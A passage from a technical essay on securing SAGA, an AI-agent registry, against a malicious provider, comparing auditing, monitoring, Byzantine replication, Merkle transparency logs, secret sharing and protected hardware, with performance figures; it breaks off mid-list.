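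Laws and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the auditor's checks are a representative sample of the provider's behaviour. That is true only if auditors look like ordinary users and the provider chooses its targets without regard to who they are. Several of the attacks they demonstrated violate the second condition. The provider can approve one forbidden contact or skip one user's identity check while treating everyone else correctly, so an auditor who registered with false credentials could still get the correct refusal.

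More auditors help only if the victim is one of them. With 1,000 auditors among a million users, a randomly chosen victim has a 0.1% chance of being an auditor. Unlike the probabilities in the formulas, this chance doesn't grow as the audit continues.

Bob can audit his own agent by asking friends whom his policy excludes to request access. He will catch a provider that lets everyone through, but not one that makes an exception only for Mallory's agent, because only Mallory sees the wrong answer and she has no reason to report it.

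He has a better chance of detecting a suppressed update. When he blocks Mallory's agent, he could block Alice's in the same update and ask her to test the block. If the provider discarded the whole update, as in the attack that Laws and colleagues ran, Alice's agent would still receive a key. A more careful attacker would evade this test by applying only the block on Alice's agent.

Users can also check the provider's decisions with each other. If the provider refuses Alice's agent, she can ask Bob whether his policy allows the contact. *Fortress* (2026) explains that such comparisons are difficult in a system where a server can show two users different versions of a post, because the users' messages to each other pass through the same server, which can alter them. Alice and Bob can avoid this problem by talking on the telephone, but one of them must first suspect that something is wrong.

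Clients can also hide which of them is making each request. In *Safety in Numbers* (Gunn, Allison and Abbott, 2016), N users request the same record at the same time through an anonymising network, and repeat this M times. To deceive one user consistently, the server has to guess in every round which request is that user's. The probability that it gives users different versions undetected is at most N^(1−M), or 0.1% with ten users and four rounds.

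This would work for a telephone directory, where every reader should see the same entry, but not for SAGA's access decisions. Bob's policy may allow Alice's agent and forbid Mallory's, so the provider has to know which of them is asking. An auditor therefore can't make the provider treat all callers alike, and exposing a lie told to one user requires a record of the provider's decisions that others can check, such as a public log.

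## Logs that let anyone check and prove misbehaviour

A public log of the provider's decisions would let Bob check the entries about his own agent and, if he found a false one, show other people the evidence. Laws and colleagues don't include such a log among their defences, but the idea is much older than AI agents, and web browsers and messaging apps already depend on it.

### Masking, detecting and proving

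Masking a fault means that users get the right result despite it, as when the honest replicas in SAGA-BFT outvote a malicious one. Detecting a fault means finding out about it, and proving it means having evidence that would convince an outsider who trusts neither side.

Suppose Bob complains that the provider let Mallory's agent through after he had blocked it, and the provider replies that it never received the block. Unless the provider signs its confirmations, Bob can't prove that he got one. SAGA-MON's verifier may have a record, but Bob would have to trust the cloud operator's account of it. An auditor whose canary action failed would also struggle to prove it to anyone else.

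Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel argue in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that detecting faults and proving them is often better than masking them. Masking f malicious servers takes 3f+1 replicas, while detecting them takes only f+1, since one honest server is enough to check the others and publish the evidence. A single server can also answer each request immediately and let the others check the answer later, when they are less busy. Detection would also help the operator of SAGA-BFT find compromised replicas and reinstall them.

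They accept that detection isn't enough when a fault does serious and irreversible harm, such as deleting every copy of a document or leaking Bob's bank account number. They also expect the threat of exposure to deter some attacks. It might deter an administrator, but probably not a runaway software agent. Someone with a stolen password might not be deterred either, because the evidence would point to the server, not the thief.

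### How PeerReview produces evidence

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a working system of this kind with two guarantees. If a server breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest participant, every honest participant eventually either has proof against at least one of the faulty servers involved or suspects it permanently. An honest server can always use its own records to refute a false accusation.

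Every server keeps a log of the messages it sends and receives. Entry k has a sequence number sₖ, a type tₖ (such as "sent" or "received") and some content cₖ. The server combines the entry with the hash of the previous one:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ || sₖ || tₖ || H(cₖ)),

where H is a hash function and || means joining values end to end. Changing an old entry would change every later hash, so a server that signs hₖ commits itself to its entire history up to that point.

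If SAGA's provider used PeerReview, Bob's block on Mallory's agent would leave the following evidence:

1. **Commit.** Bob's client sends the update. The provider logs it and replies with a signature on the entry's number and hash, so Bob can prove that the provider received it.
2. **Collect.** Bob's client forwards this signature to the provider's witnesses, which are other computers with the job of checking the provider.
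3. **Compare.** The witnesses request all the log entries between the oldest and newest signatures they hold. If the provider has deleted Bob's update, or keeps one log for Bob and another for everyone else, it can't produce a single chain that matches every signature.
4. **Replay.** Each witness runs the logged requests through a correct copy of the provider's software. If the copy refuses Mallory's agent but the log records a released key, the witness has proof of a fault.
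5. **Publish.** The witness shares the signed log, and anyone with the software can repeat the check.

If the provider doesn't respond to the witnesses, they can suspect it of misbehaviour but can't prove it, because a slow network would look the same. Honest participants then stop dealing with the provider until it responds.

In one test, three malicious servers in a peer-to-peer email system denied that a stored file existed. PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer. It requires that each malicious server have at least one honest witness and that the servers' software always give the same output for the same input.

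PeerReview also can't expose a message between two malicious parties until its effects reach an honest one. If the provider secretly gives Mallory's agent a key, nobody else can tell. If her agent takes part in PeerReview and uses the key to contact Bob's agent, its log has to show where the key came from. A truthful log would incriminate the provider, but a false one would incriminate Mallory's agent and might let the provider escape detection.

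False information from outside the system is another problem. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Similarly, a provider could log a false approval for Mallory if the identity service didn't sign its answers.

Replaying everything also slows the system down. When file servers checked one another, with two witnesses per server, their throughput fell to about a third, although they could handle short bursts at nearly full speed by postponing the checks. Witnesses see whatever they replay, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving out parts of the system that handle private data. A provider that followed this advice strictly would have to leave out its contact policies, but the witnesses need these to check access decisions.

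### A log with six entries

A Merkle tree arranges hashes so that Bob can check one entry without downloading or replaying the rest. The prototype in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), which is for messages between different organisations' agents, uses typical hashing rules. The hash of an entry m is H(0x00 || H(m)), and the hash of two neighbouring nodes L and R is H(0x01 || L || R). The different prefixes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

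Suppose the provider's log has four entries with hashes L1 to L4, and L3 is Bob's block on Mallory's agent. The provider hashes L1 and L2 together to get A, L3 and L4 to get B, and A and B to get the root, R4. It signs R4 along with the number of entries. Later it adds two more entries, and the tree looks like this:

```
             R6
           /    \
         R4      C
        /  \    /  \
       A    B  L5  L6
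      / \  / \
    L1 L2 L3 L4
```

To prove that the four-entry log contains Bob's block, the provider sends him an **inclusion proof** made up of L4 and A. Bob computes L3 from his own copy of the update, combines it with L4 to get B, and combines A with B. If the result equals the signed root R4, his entry is in the log exactly as he wrote it. The proof grows much more slowly than the log. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports proofs of 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, which is 14 hashes of 32 bytes each. A billion entries would need about 30 hashes.

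A **consistency proof** shows that the provider has only added entries since R4. The provider sends Bob the hash C, and Bob combines R4 with C and checks that the result matches the new signed root, R6. If the provider had removed or altered Bob's block, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to R4, and the provider couldn't find a value of C that made the results match. The same method works for other tree sizes, though it may require a few more hashes.

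Even with these proofs, the provider could keep two logs. It could show Bob a tree that contains his block and everyone else a tree that doesn't, with valid proofs for both. This is called equivocation, and it leaves strong evidence because the provider has signed two different roots for logs of the same length. But someone has to see both roots to detect it.

Independent witnesses can ensure this, and they have less to do here than in PeerReview. Each witness remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a consistency proof. Bob's client then rejects any root without enough witness signatures. If the client requires three signatures out of four, one dishonest witness can't get two conflicting roots accepted, for the same reason as with four Byzantine-resilient replicas. Unlike a replica, a witness handles only hashes and doesn't have to run the provider's software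 or see its data.

The witnesses must be independent. In the agent messaging prototype, the log and a witness sign the same root with separate keys, but this would offer little protection if one administrator held both keys.

### What Bob could check for himself

In one possible log for SAGA, Bob signs each version of his contact policy, and the provider returns a signed promise to log it. The log contains a hash of the policy mixed with a random number, so other readers can't guess what the policy says. Whenever the provider releases one of Bob's keys, it logs which agent received the key. Bob's client regularly fetches the entries about his agent, checks them against a root that the witnesses have signed, and compares them with its own copy of his policy.

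A log addresses the main weakness of client-side auditing, which is that a provider can cheat Bob alone and treat every auditor correctly. Bob's own client checks the log, so singling him out doesn't help the provider. If the provider logs a key release that Bob's policy forbids, he can publish the policy and the log entry, and anyone can see that they conflict.

Bob also needs to know that he has received all the entries about his agent. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that a log operator could return ten valid entries and withhold ten others, because an inclusion proof doesn't show whether any are missing. Bob could download the whole log, but that is impractical with a large provider. A better option is to sort the tree by agent name, so that each agent has only one possible place in it and the provider can't hide a second record elsewhere.

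| Attack | What Bob or Alice could find | Could they prove it to others? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider promises to log Bob's block but doesn't | A signed promise with no matching entry | Yes |
| The provider replaces Bob's policy | An entry without his signature | Yes |
| The provider releases a key against Bob's policy | A logged release that the policy forbids | Yes, if Bob reveals the policy |
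| The provider skips Mallory's identity check | A registration that looks normal | No, unless the identity service signs its approvals |
| The provider ignores a permitted request from Alice's agent | Nothing in the log | No |
| A database server secretly leaks one of Bob's keys | Nothing until someone uses the key | No |

Alice could compare a signed refusal with Bob's policy, but if the provider never answers, she has nothing to compare. She could send her request through several witnesses, as PeerReview does with unanswered messages, though they could only suspect the provider of ignoring her.

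The leaked key is easier to deal with. Bob's agent could reject any one-time key that arrives without proof that the provider logged its release to the agent presenting it. The leak would remain invisible, but the stolen key would be useless unless the provider also logged a false release.

This rule would delay new contacts, because an agent would have to wait until the witnesses had signed a root containing its entry. The provider could instead issue a signed promise to log the release later. That would be faster, but Mallory's agent could then obtain Bob's bank account number before the entry appeared.

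### Experience with certificates and messaging keys

Certificate Transparency is the largest system of this kind. If a certificate authority issues a website's certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. Chrome and Safari therefore generally reject certificates that lack signed promises from the operators of public logs to include them. Zhang writes that these logs now protect billions of certificates. The Go programming language has a similar log for software packages. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, notes that it prevents anyone from silently replacing a published package but accepts packages that attackers publish themselves.

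A log entry helps only if someone looks at it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address where Cloudflare runs a public service that looks up internet names. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when other people reported them. The log monitoring system that Cloudflare offers its customers didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

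Bob is unlikely to find a false entry by reading a log himself, since even an internet security company can overlook false entries about its own service for a year and a half. His software would have to check the log automatically and alert him only when something was wrong. Key transparency, which applies the same idea to encrypted messaging, is a good model. The messaging company logs which public key belongs to which user, and a user's phone can compare the logged key with the one it holds. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage introduced versions in 2023. The same approach would suit an agent's policy, because Bob's client already has the correct version.

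### Finding the replica to blame

Bob's evidence would show that the provider broke its rules, but the operator also has to know which server to replace. Tang and colleagues designed CFT-Forensics to identify malicious servers in Raft and similar systems. The leader signs every entry it proposes, followers sign their confirmations, and voters sign their votes. The replicas keep the signatures from the majority that confirmed the latest entry and from the majority that elected each leader.

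These signatures expose the attacks that let a single malicious server break Raft. A leader that sends Bob's block to one replica and a different policy to another has signed two conflicting entries during the same term as leader. A follower that confirms the block without storing it, then helps elect a leader that lacks it, has signed both the confirmation and the vote.

Tang and colleagues proved that an auditor with access to the servers' records can identify at least one culprit whenever two honest replicas have committed conflicting entries. The auditor isn't guaranteed to find more than one, because a single malicious server can cause the conflict.

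The extra signatures add relatively little overhead. With four servers in different US data centres and 256-byte messages, the modified Raft reached 87.8% of ordinary Raft's peak throughput, and latency rose by 44 ms, or 46%. In OpenCBDC, an open-source digital currency system, throughput fell by 2.2% and latency rose by 14.5%. CFT-Forensics adds 162 bytes to each exchange that copies entries to a follower, compared with 388 for PeerReview. These tests measured only speed, and Tang and colleagues ran the attacks and the search for culprits in a separate simulator.

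Applied to SAGA, CFT-Forensics could prove misbehaviour only when replicas conflict, so it would miss a malicious leader that sends the same false policy to every follower. If Bob signed his policies, followers could catch this by rejecting any change without his signature. CFT-Forensics would also miss false answers to Alice's agent unless the leader signed them and someone compared them with the log.

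Switching to SAGA-BFT wouldn't necessarily help the operator find the culprit, because a protocol can mask a fault without identifying who caused it. Tang and colleagues note that some Byzantine-resilient protocols don't provide evidence of who caused a fault.

### Logs in agent systems

Some agent registries already include public logs. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) specifies a registry that ties each agent to an internet domain name and records every lifecycle event, such as the agent's registration, in an append-only log. GoDaddy, the domain registration company, says it built a production version with a Merkle tree in a few months. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, an agent becomes active only once its log entry exists. The registry's web pages display GoDaddy's summaries of the Merkle proofs and instructions for checking them.

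This is close to what Bob would need to check his agent's registration. He couldn't use it to check whether the provider followed his contact policy, because the log covers agents' identities and status, not decisions about who may contact them.

Research proposals for registries have been tested less. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with an append-only record of when each version of an agent is active, deprecated, retired or revoked. Its published tests covered only search, with eight agents and 24 queries, so they provide no evidence about tampering. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proposes using Merkle logs to record when agents' identities are created, updated and revoked. McCann's design has registries sign every package they distribute, but it assumes that attackers can't compromise the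 registry's own server, which an insider at SAGA's provider might do.

Zhang's PunkGo software logs agents' actions on their owner's computer and handled about 400 actions a second in tests. It lacks two protections that a provider would need. It doesn't protect against someone with full administrator access, and it doesn't yet compare roots with outsiders to expose equivocation.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) deals with equivocation by publishing the log's roots on a blockchain, where everyone can see the same ones. In tests on mostly artificial workloads, its prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python detected every attempt to edit, delete, reorder or fork the log. The blockchain entries cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. But the system can't guarantee that every event reaches the log, and an attacker who takes control of the agent's computer can add false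 entries from then on.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a shared tamper-evident log and signed records from each participant as basic controls for agents that work across organisations. It also warns that a signature proves only that the signer vouched for the record, not that the action took place. So if the provider alone signs the records of its decisions, an insider there can sign false ones.

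Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a log that witnesses also sign. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 ms on a laptop with a simulated log, but no service had adopted the scheme by mid-2026. An agent can also avoid leaving receipts by using only services that don't issue them.

In SAGA, Bob's agent could keep a similar receipt for every contact it accepts. Bob could then compare these receipts with the provider's log of released keys, and a contact without a matching release would point to a leaked key. Mallory's agent would leave a receipt because it has to contact Bob's agent to use the key.

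## Private data, which none of the three protects

A leaked one-time key may be noticed when an agent uses it to contact Bob's agent, but a stolen passphrase may never be noticed in SAGA, because the thief can try it on Alice's other accounts instead. In the theft Laws and colleagues carried out, the attacker keeps a copy of Alice's email address and passphrase even if the operator later replaces the compromised protocol manager.

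### Why every check passes

All three defences work by checking the provider's results, and copying data doesn't change those results. A replica that has copied Alice's record can still vote correctly every time, and a controller that has saved her passphrase can still answer every test request correctly.

Laws and colleagues acknowledge that neither replication nor auditing protects private data. They don't say this about monitoring, but it follows from the design, because the verifier would find no mismatch in its records if a malicious server copied the data. A public log wouldn't reveal the theft either, because the server has no reason to log it.

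Ordinary security tools that detect unusual outgoing traffic might catch someone copying the whole user registry. At WorkOS, an employee noticed such activity only after the intruding agent had copied records in bulk. The theft of a single passphrase is much easier to hide because it is only a few bytes long.

An auditor could also register with an email address used nowhere else and wait for junk mail to arrive. This would expose only a thief who used that address, perhaps months later.

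### How a leaked key becomes forbidden contact

In another of the executed attacks, a malicious database copied all of an agent's one-time keys. These are only the public halves, so they can't be used to decrypt messages. But Bob's agent accepts any valid key without consulting his policy, so Mallory's registered agent could use a stolen key to gain access that the policy would have denied.

A stolen passphrase can have the same effect, because the provider will faithfully enforce any contact policy that the thief submits in Alice's name.

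### More copies and more readers

Replication protects the provider's decisions by giving every database replica a full copy of the registries, so a single malicious replica can leak them all. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of compromising each server, the chance that at least one replica is malicious is 3.0% with Raft's three database replicas and 3.9% with SAGA-BFT's four. To tolerate three faults, Raft needs seven replicas and SAGA-BFT needs ten, which raises the chances to 6.8% and 9.6%.

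Laws and colleagues don't discuss this increase, but it follows from the number of copies. In *Efficient Verifiable Secret Sharing with Share Recovery in BFT Protocols*, Basu, Tomescu and colleagues (2019) point out more generally that Byzantine-resilient replication provides no privacy guarantee. Giving each replica to a different team or cloud company makes false decisions less likely, but it also lets more people read the data.

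In SAGA-BFT, each of the four controller replicas would have to check Alice's login independently, so with SAGA's current login method all four would receive her passphrase.

Monitoring creates a different risk because the verifier's records contain decrypted requests, including the passphrases of everyone who registers or logs in. The database stores only a hash of each passphrase, so a thief might prefer to steal from the verifier. This too is an inference, though Bourdrez, Krawczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The OPAQUE Augmented Password-Authenticated Key Exchange (aPAKE) Protocol*, warn that passwords are exposed wherever a system decrypts TLS traffic, and that servers sometimes log them by accident. An operator could reduce the risk by having the proxy replace each passphrase with its hash before recording the request, since the verifier needs only the hash to check the stored record.

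Auditing adds little exposure, because auditors see only the answers to their own requests.

### Logging in without revealing the passphrase

OPAQUE, the protocol that Bourdrez and colleagues specify, lets users log in with a password that the server never sees, even at registration. The calculation resembles the Diffie–Hellman exchange. Alice's client turns her passphrase into a number h and picks a random number r, and the provider holds a secret key k:

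1. The client sends hʳ. Because r is random, this tells the provider nothing about h.
2. The provider raises it to the power k and returns hʳᵏ.
3. The client removes r by raising the result to the power 1/r, which leaves hᵏ.

At registration, the client uses hᵏ to create a sealed record called an envelope, which the provider stores. At each login, the client repeats the exchange, uses the envelope to recover its login key, and proves to the provider that it has the key. A malicious protocol manager, or a thief reading the verifier's records, would no longer find a passphrase to copy.

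Weak passphrases would still be at risk. An attacker who has both k and the stored records can test passphrase guesses offline, and an insider at the provider may have both. Bourdrez and colleagues recommend slow hash functions to make each guess take longer. OPAQUE also prevents attackers from preparing a table of common passphrases in advance. SAGA's protocol, as written, hashes the passphrase alone, so one such table would work against every user, although Syros and colleagues tell providers to follow best practice for passwords.

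OPAQUE also depends on Alice's software following the protocol. If she logs in through the provider's web page, a malicious provider could change the page to send her passphrase in plaintext.

SAGA might not need a passphrase. Alice already has a private signing key, and the provider already stores her certificate, so she could log in by signing a random number that the provider sends. This would be simpler than OPAQUE, but she would need a way to recover her account if she lost the key.

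### Storing less

Email addresses are harder to remove because they are part of agents' names and contact policies refer to them. If the provider stored only a hash of Alice's address, it could no longer apply a rule that admits any agent from her company, and an attacker could still test likely addresses against the hash.

The provider could give Alice a random name and keep only her company's domain readable. The outside identity service would then have to keep a record of her identity, so that others could still trace her agents. A thief would have to attack the identity service to get her address.

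The database also records who contacts whom, because the provider enforces budgets by keeping a separate counter for each pair of agents from their first contact. Bob could limit this by giving all callers a shared budget, but one caller could then use it all up.

One-time keys are the easiest to cut back, because Bob decides how many to upload at a time. With smaller batches, a thief gets fewer keys at once, but Bob's client has to upload new ones more often.

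### Splitting a secret among four replicas

Secret sharing splits data so that no single replica can read it. Suppose Bob's client stores the number 7 across four replicas. It picks a random multiplier, here 5, and calculates 7 + 5x for x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, keeping only the remainder after division by 13.

| Replica | x | 7 + 5x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| S2 | 2 | 17 | 4 |
| S3 | 3 | 22 | 9 |
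| S4 | 4 | 27 | 1 |

Any two shares recover the secret. From S1 to S2, the share changes by 4 − 12 = −8, which is 5 modulo 13, so the multiplier is 5. The secret is therefore 12 − 5 = 7.

A single share reveals nothing about the secret. S1's share is 12, which is the secret plus the multiplier, modulo 13, but every secret from 0 to 12 fits some multiplier, and all multipliers are equally likely. Real systems use a much larger prime than 13. To keep a secret from any f replicas, the client adds more random terms, up to xᶠ, and recovering the secret then takes f+1 shares.

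A malicious replica can still return a false share. If S4 reported 5 instead of 1, combining its share with S1's would give 10 instead of 7. Alice's agent can avoid this by waiting for three shares that fit the same straight line. At least two of the three will be correct, and two correct shares determine the line.

If each replica has a 1% chance of being compromised, secret sharing cuts the risk of a leak from 3.9% to about 0.06%, the chance that at least two of the four are compromised. An attacker could still compromise one replica this month and another next month, then combine their shares. To prevent this, the replicas can periodically refresh their shares by adding a random multiple of x that none of them knows. If they added 3x, the shares would become 2, 10, 5 and 0. Any two of the new shares still give the secret, 7, but S1's old share and S2's new one give 1.

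One-time keys would suit this method because the provider can pass on a key without reading it. Bob's client could split each key among the database replicas. After the controller approved a contact, each honest replica would encrypt its share for Alice's agent, which would combine the shares and check Bob's signature on the key. A single malicious replica could then leak only a useless share. None of the sources proposes this for SAGA, and nobody has tested it.

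Contact policies are harder to protect. The access control engine has to read Bob's policy to apply it, so replicas that reassembled the policy for each decision would expose it again. Cryptographers have methods for computing on shares without combining them, but these would make each decision slower and more complex.

### Systems that combine secrecy with Byzantine resilience

Existing systems usually store the encrypted data on every replica and split only the encryption key. *MVP-ORAM* (Vassantlal, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) credits DepSpace (2008) as the first system to add secret sharing to this kind of replication. DepSpace and a successor were about as fast as comparable systems without secrecy, but they couldn't restore a failed replica's state or change the group of replicas. COBRA (2022) added both features, as well as protection against attackers who move from one replica to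 another.

Even when data is encrypted, a malicious replica can see which records clients use and when. A database insider might infer from this which agents are in contact. For each access, MVP-ORAM has the client read and rewrite a whole path through a tree of encrypted blocks, so the replicas can't easily tell which block the client wanted.

Vassantlal and colleagues compared the two systems on Amazon's cloud with 50 clients:

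| System | What it hides | Operations a second, 4 servers | Latency, 4 servers | Operations a second, 7 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA | Contents | 3,767 | 12 ms | 3,446 |
| MVP-ORAM | Contents and most access patterns | 356 | 130 ms | 355 |

Hiding the contents therefore seems practical for an agent registry, but hiding access patterns reduces performance roughly tenfold. MVP-ORAM also assumes that the clients sharing a data store trust one another, which SAGA's users have no reason to do. The provider's controller could act as the client, but it would then have access to everything hidden from the database.

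### Hardware that hides data from the operator

Protected hardware lets the provider read data only inside a sealed part of the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes one widely used design. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud operator's software never has. It also signs a report on the code that the machine loaded, a process called attestation. Alice's client could refuse to send her passphrase unless the report matched an approved version of the provider's code.

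Unlike secret sharing, this would let the access control engine read Bob's policy while hiding it from administrators. But the report shows only which code is running, and the hardware would protect approved code even if it copied passphrases. Someone independent would therefore have to review each version.

Replication on protected hardware is reasonably fast. *Recipe* (2025) presents protocols that ran 5 to 24 times faster than a conventional Byzantine-resilient system. Encrypting all data that left the protected area halved their throughput. *ODYSSEY* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a latency of 0.4 to 0.5 seconds for a blockchain on three protected servers connected over a wide-area network. It also reports that four earlier confidential blockchains were open to attackers who infer secrets from memory access patterns. In ODYSSEY, each client chooses which servers may process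 its data, and the others accept the results because they trust the hardware.

Recent research gives reasons to doubt that trust. The cloud company usually owns the physical machines, and Asad and colleagues note that the design relies on the company not to tamper with them. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. On the Intel systems, they could then forge attestation reports. Intel's short announcement about this research, also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), restates that the company considers such physical attacks out of scope. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that makes a protected machine keep old data without detecting it. On a SAGA server, such a device might keep an old contact policy in force after Bob had blocked Mallory's agent.

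Other attacks need no physical access. Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) used software alone to extract the secret behind attestation on the first generation of AMD processors with this design. An attacker with this secret can make an outdated machine appear fully updated. *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious cloud software can read and change a protected machine's memory. *SKYFALL*, due to appear at a 2027 conference, reports another way for such software to read protected data.

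Even a genuine attestation report may not show where Alice's data is going. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from showing the client a legitimate server's report while diverting the connection to another machine.

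Protected hardware would still stop an administrator with a stolen password who lacked the skill for such attacks. It protects much less against the cloud company itself, which controls both the software and the building.

An operator could use secret sharing to split private data among several protected machines, so that an attacker would have to break into more than one. The machines would need different designs, because a flaw in one design could expose every replica that used it. Asad and colleagues name three designs, from AMD, Intel and Arm, so at least two of four replicas would share one, and a flaw in it could expose the two shares needed to recover a secret. The operator could require three shares instead, but if one replica refused to answer, users would then need all three of the others.

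## What each defence costs

Monitoring and auditing reduce the provider's capacity only slightly, whereas Byzantine-resilient replication can remove almost all of it. When Laws and colleagues measured how many contact requests the provider could handle, SAGA-MON (monitoring) handled about 95% as many as ordinary SAGA, SAGA-AUD (auditing) about 85% and SAGA-BFT (replication) about 1%. However, a single request took only about two seconds longer under SAGA-BFT, which users may hardly notice because their agents' language models take much longer to run. Much of SAGA-BFT's lost capacity seems to come from the researchers' choice of database, since other Byzantine-resilient systems lose far less.

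### Requests per minute

The benchmark ran the whole provider on one computer with a 16-core processor, with each server in its own container on a virtual network. SAGA, SAGA-MON and SAGA-AUD used RethinkDB with three replicas, and SAGA-BFT used BigchainDB with four, so each version could tolerate one faulty database replica. In the SAGA-AUD tests, audit requests made up 25% of the load.

Suppose an ordinary SAGA provider can handle 10,000 contact requests a minute. At the measured ratios, it could handle about 9,500 with monitoring, 8,500 with auditing and 100 with SAGA-BFT. An operator could bring SAGA-BFT back up to 10,000 by splitting the registries into 100 shards with four database replicas each. That would take 400 database servers instead of three, even if the shards divided the work perfectly.

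The versions ranked similarly when users uploaded new one-time keys in batches of 10, 100 or 1,000. All of them handled more uploads per minute with smaller batches. Users who keep their batches small to limit theft have to upload more often, and under SAGA-BFT the replicas must agree on every upload.

Laws and colleagues repeated the test with groups large enough to tolerate two and then three faults, which took five and seven replicas for RethinkDB and seven and ten for BigchainDB. Throughput fell slightly in every version, and the gaps between versions stayed much the same. An operator that has accepted the slowdown from tolerating one malicious replica would therefore lose little more speed by tolerating three, although it would have to pay for more servers.

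### Seconds per task

To estimate latency, the time one request takes, Laws and colleagues considered two agents in Europe and Asia, a controller on the US East Coast and a database on the West Coast. The provider's part of a task took 0.323 seconds with SAGA and 2.452 seconds with SAGA-BFT. Monitoring and auditing each added at most 0.015 seconds.

The table adds the time that the models spent thinking and the time that messages spent travelling between the agents.

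| Task | Model thinking | Messages between agents | Total with SAGA | Total with SAGA-BFT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 8.3 s | 0.6 s | 9.2 s | 11.4 s | 23% |
| Filing an expense report | 18.6 s | 0.7 s | 19.6 s | 21.7 s | 11% |
| Writing a blog post together | 34.3 s | 0.9 s | 35.5 s | 37.6 s | 6% |

Laws and colleagues conclude that this delay is reasonable where security is critical. But the percentages depend heavily on the models. If the model that scheduled the meeting ran for only two seconds, SAGA-BFT would make the task take 74% longer. Long conversations would also be delayed more, because they need to contact the provider more often.

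Latency rose about eightfold while throughput fell about a hundredfold, probably because the latency test ran between continents and the throughput test ran on a single computer. Much of the 0.323 seconds is likely to be travel time between continents, which affects every version of SAGA. On a single computer, messages take almost no time to travel, so the speed of the database matters much more.

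The latency figures also hold only while the provider has spare capacity. If a SAGA-BFT provider could handle 100 requests a minute but received 200, its queue would grow by 100 every minute. After ten minutes, a new request would wait ten minutes for its turn.

Part of the extra two seconds may come from a setting that the operator could change. BigchainDB relies on Tendermint, and according to Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, Tendermint's current software pauses for one second after each block by default to collect late votes. An operator can let a replica skip the pause once it has all the votes. Laws and colleagues assumed that all the database replicas were on the same local network, where the voting itself should take very little time.

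Putting all the replicas in one place would also make it easier for one insider to reach them all. In *The design, architecture and performance of the Tendermint Blockchain Network*, Cason, Fynn and colleagues tested the protocol on servers spread around the world. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi report that a block in this test took an average of 2.14 seconds with 16 replicas and 2.53 seconds with 128. Apart from the one-second pause, most of that time went into proposing and voting, so a SAGA-BFT provider with widely separated replicas would probably be slower than the table suggests.

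### What the tests left out

The most important omission is the controller. Laws and colleagues replicated only the database, arguing that it accounts for most of the cost. That may be true of ordinary SAGA, but a Byzantine-resilient controller would need its own rounds of voting. Heraclius, the Federal Reserve's prototype, takes three rounds to look up a single value.

If each of three rounds added as much delay as BigchainDB did, a contact request would take about 6.7 seconds and scheduling a meeting would take 69% longer than with SAGA. These estimates are probably too high, because Lovejoy and colleagues measured an average latency of 0.2 seconds for all three rounds in Heraclius, with every server in one cloud region. But the 2.452 seconds measured for SAGA-BFT is for a provider whose controller a single insider could still corrupt.

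Running everything on one computer gives each replica less computing power than separate machines would, but it also avoids network delays. Each BigchainDB replica consists of a server program, a copy of Tendermint and a MongoDB database, so four replicas put 12 programs on the same processor and ten put 30. The shared processor was probably not the main limit on SAGA-BFT's performance, because more than doubling the number of replicas reduced throughput only slightly. Network delays can slow BigchainDB considerably. In *Hybrid Blockchain Database Systems*, Ge, Loghin and colleagues (2022) found that its throughput fell from 150 to about 50 transactions a second when a round trip between servers took 60 ms.

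The 85% figure for auditing depends on the choice to make audits a quarter of the load. If an audit request took as much work as an ordinary one, other users would have 75% of the capacity. The figure is higher, probably because audits took less work on average or because the count included some of them.

The published audit cycle registers 20 new agents a minute. By Syros and colleagues' timings, these registrations would take the provider about 4.3 seconds, while 10,000 contact requests would take 15 seconds. A single auditor could therefore account for 22% of the provider's work while making well under 1% of the requests. Auditors who reused their existing agents would create much less work for the provider.

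The 95% figure for monitoring excludes the resources the verifier needs. The operator has to store decrypted requests securely, keep a second copy of the registries up to date, and run a proxy that every request passes through. If there is only one proxy and it fails, the whole service stops. Two proxies and two verifiers would bring SAGA-MON to ten servers, so at low traffic SAGA-BFT, with eight, might use fewer machines.

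### A slow database

Laws and colleagues justify their choice of BigchainDB by citing Ge and colleagues, whose study they say showed it to be competitive with other Byzantine-resilient databases. The study gives weak support for this. Ge and colleagues ran several databases in containers on one large computer, with four servers for each database and a workload that was half reads and half updates. They wrote two versions of a design called Veritas, one using Tendermint and the other using Kafka, a messaging system that tolerates only crashes. At their best, the three systems handled these numbers of transactions a second:

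- Veritas with Kafka: 27,335
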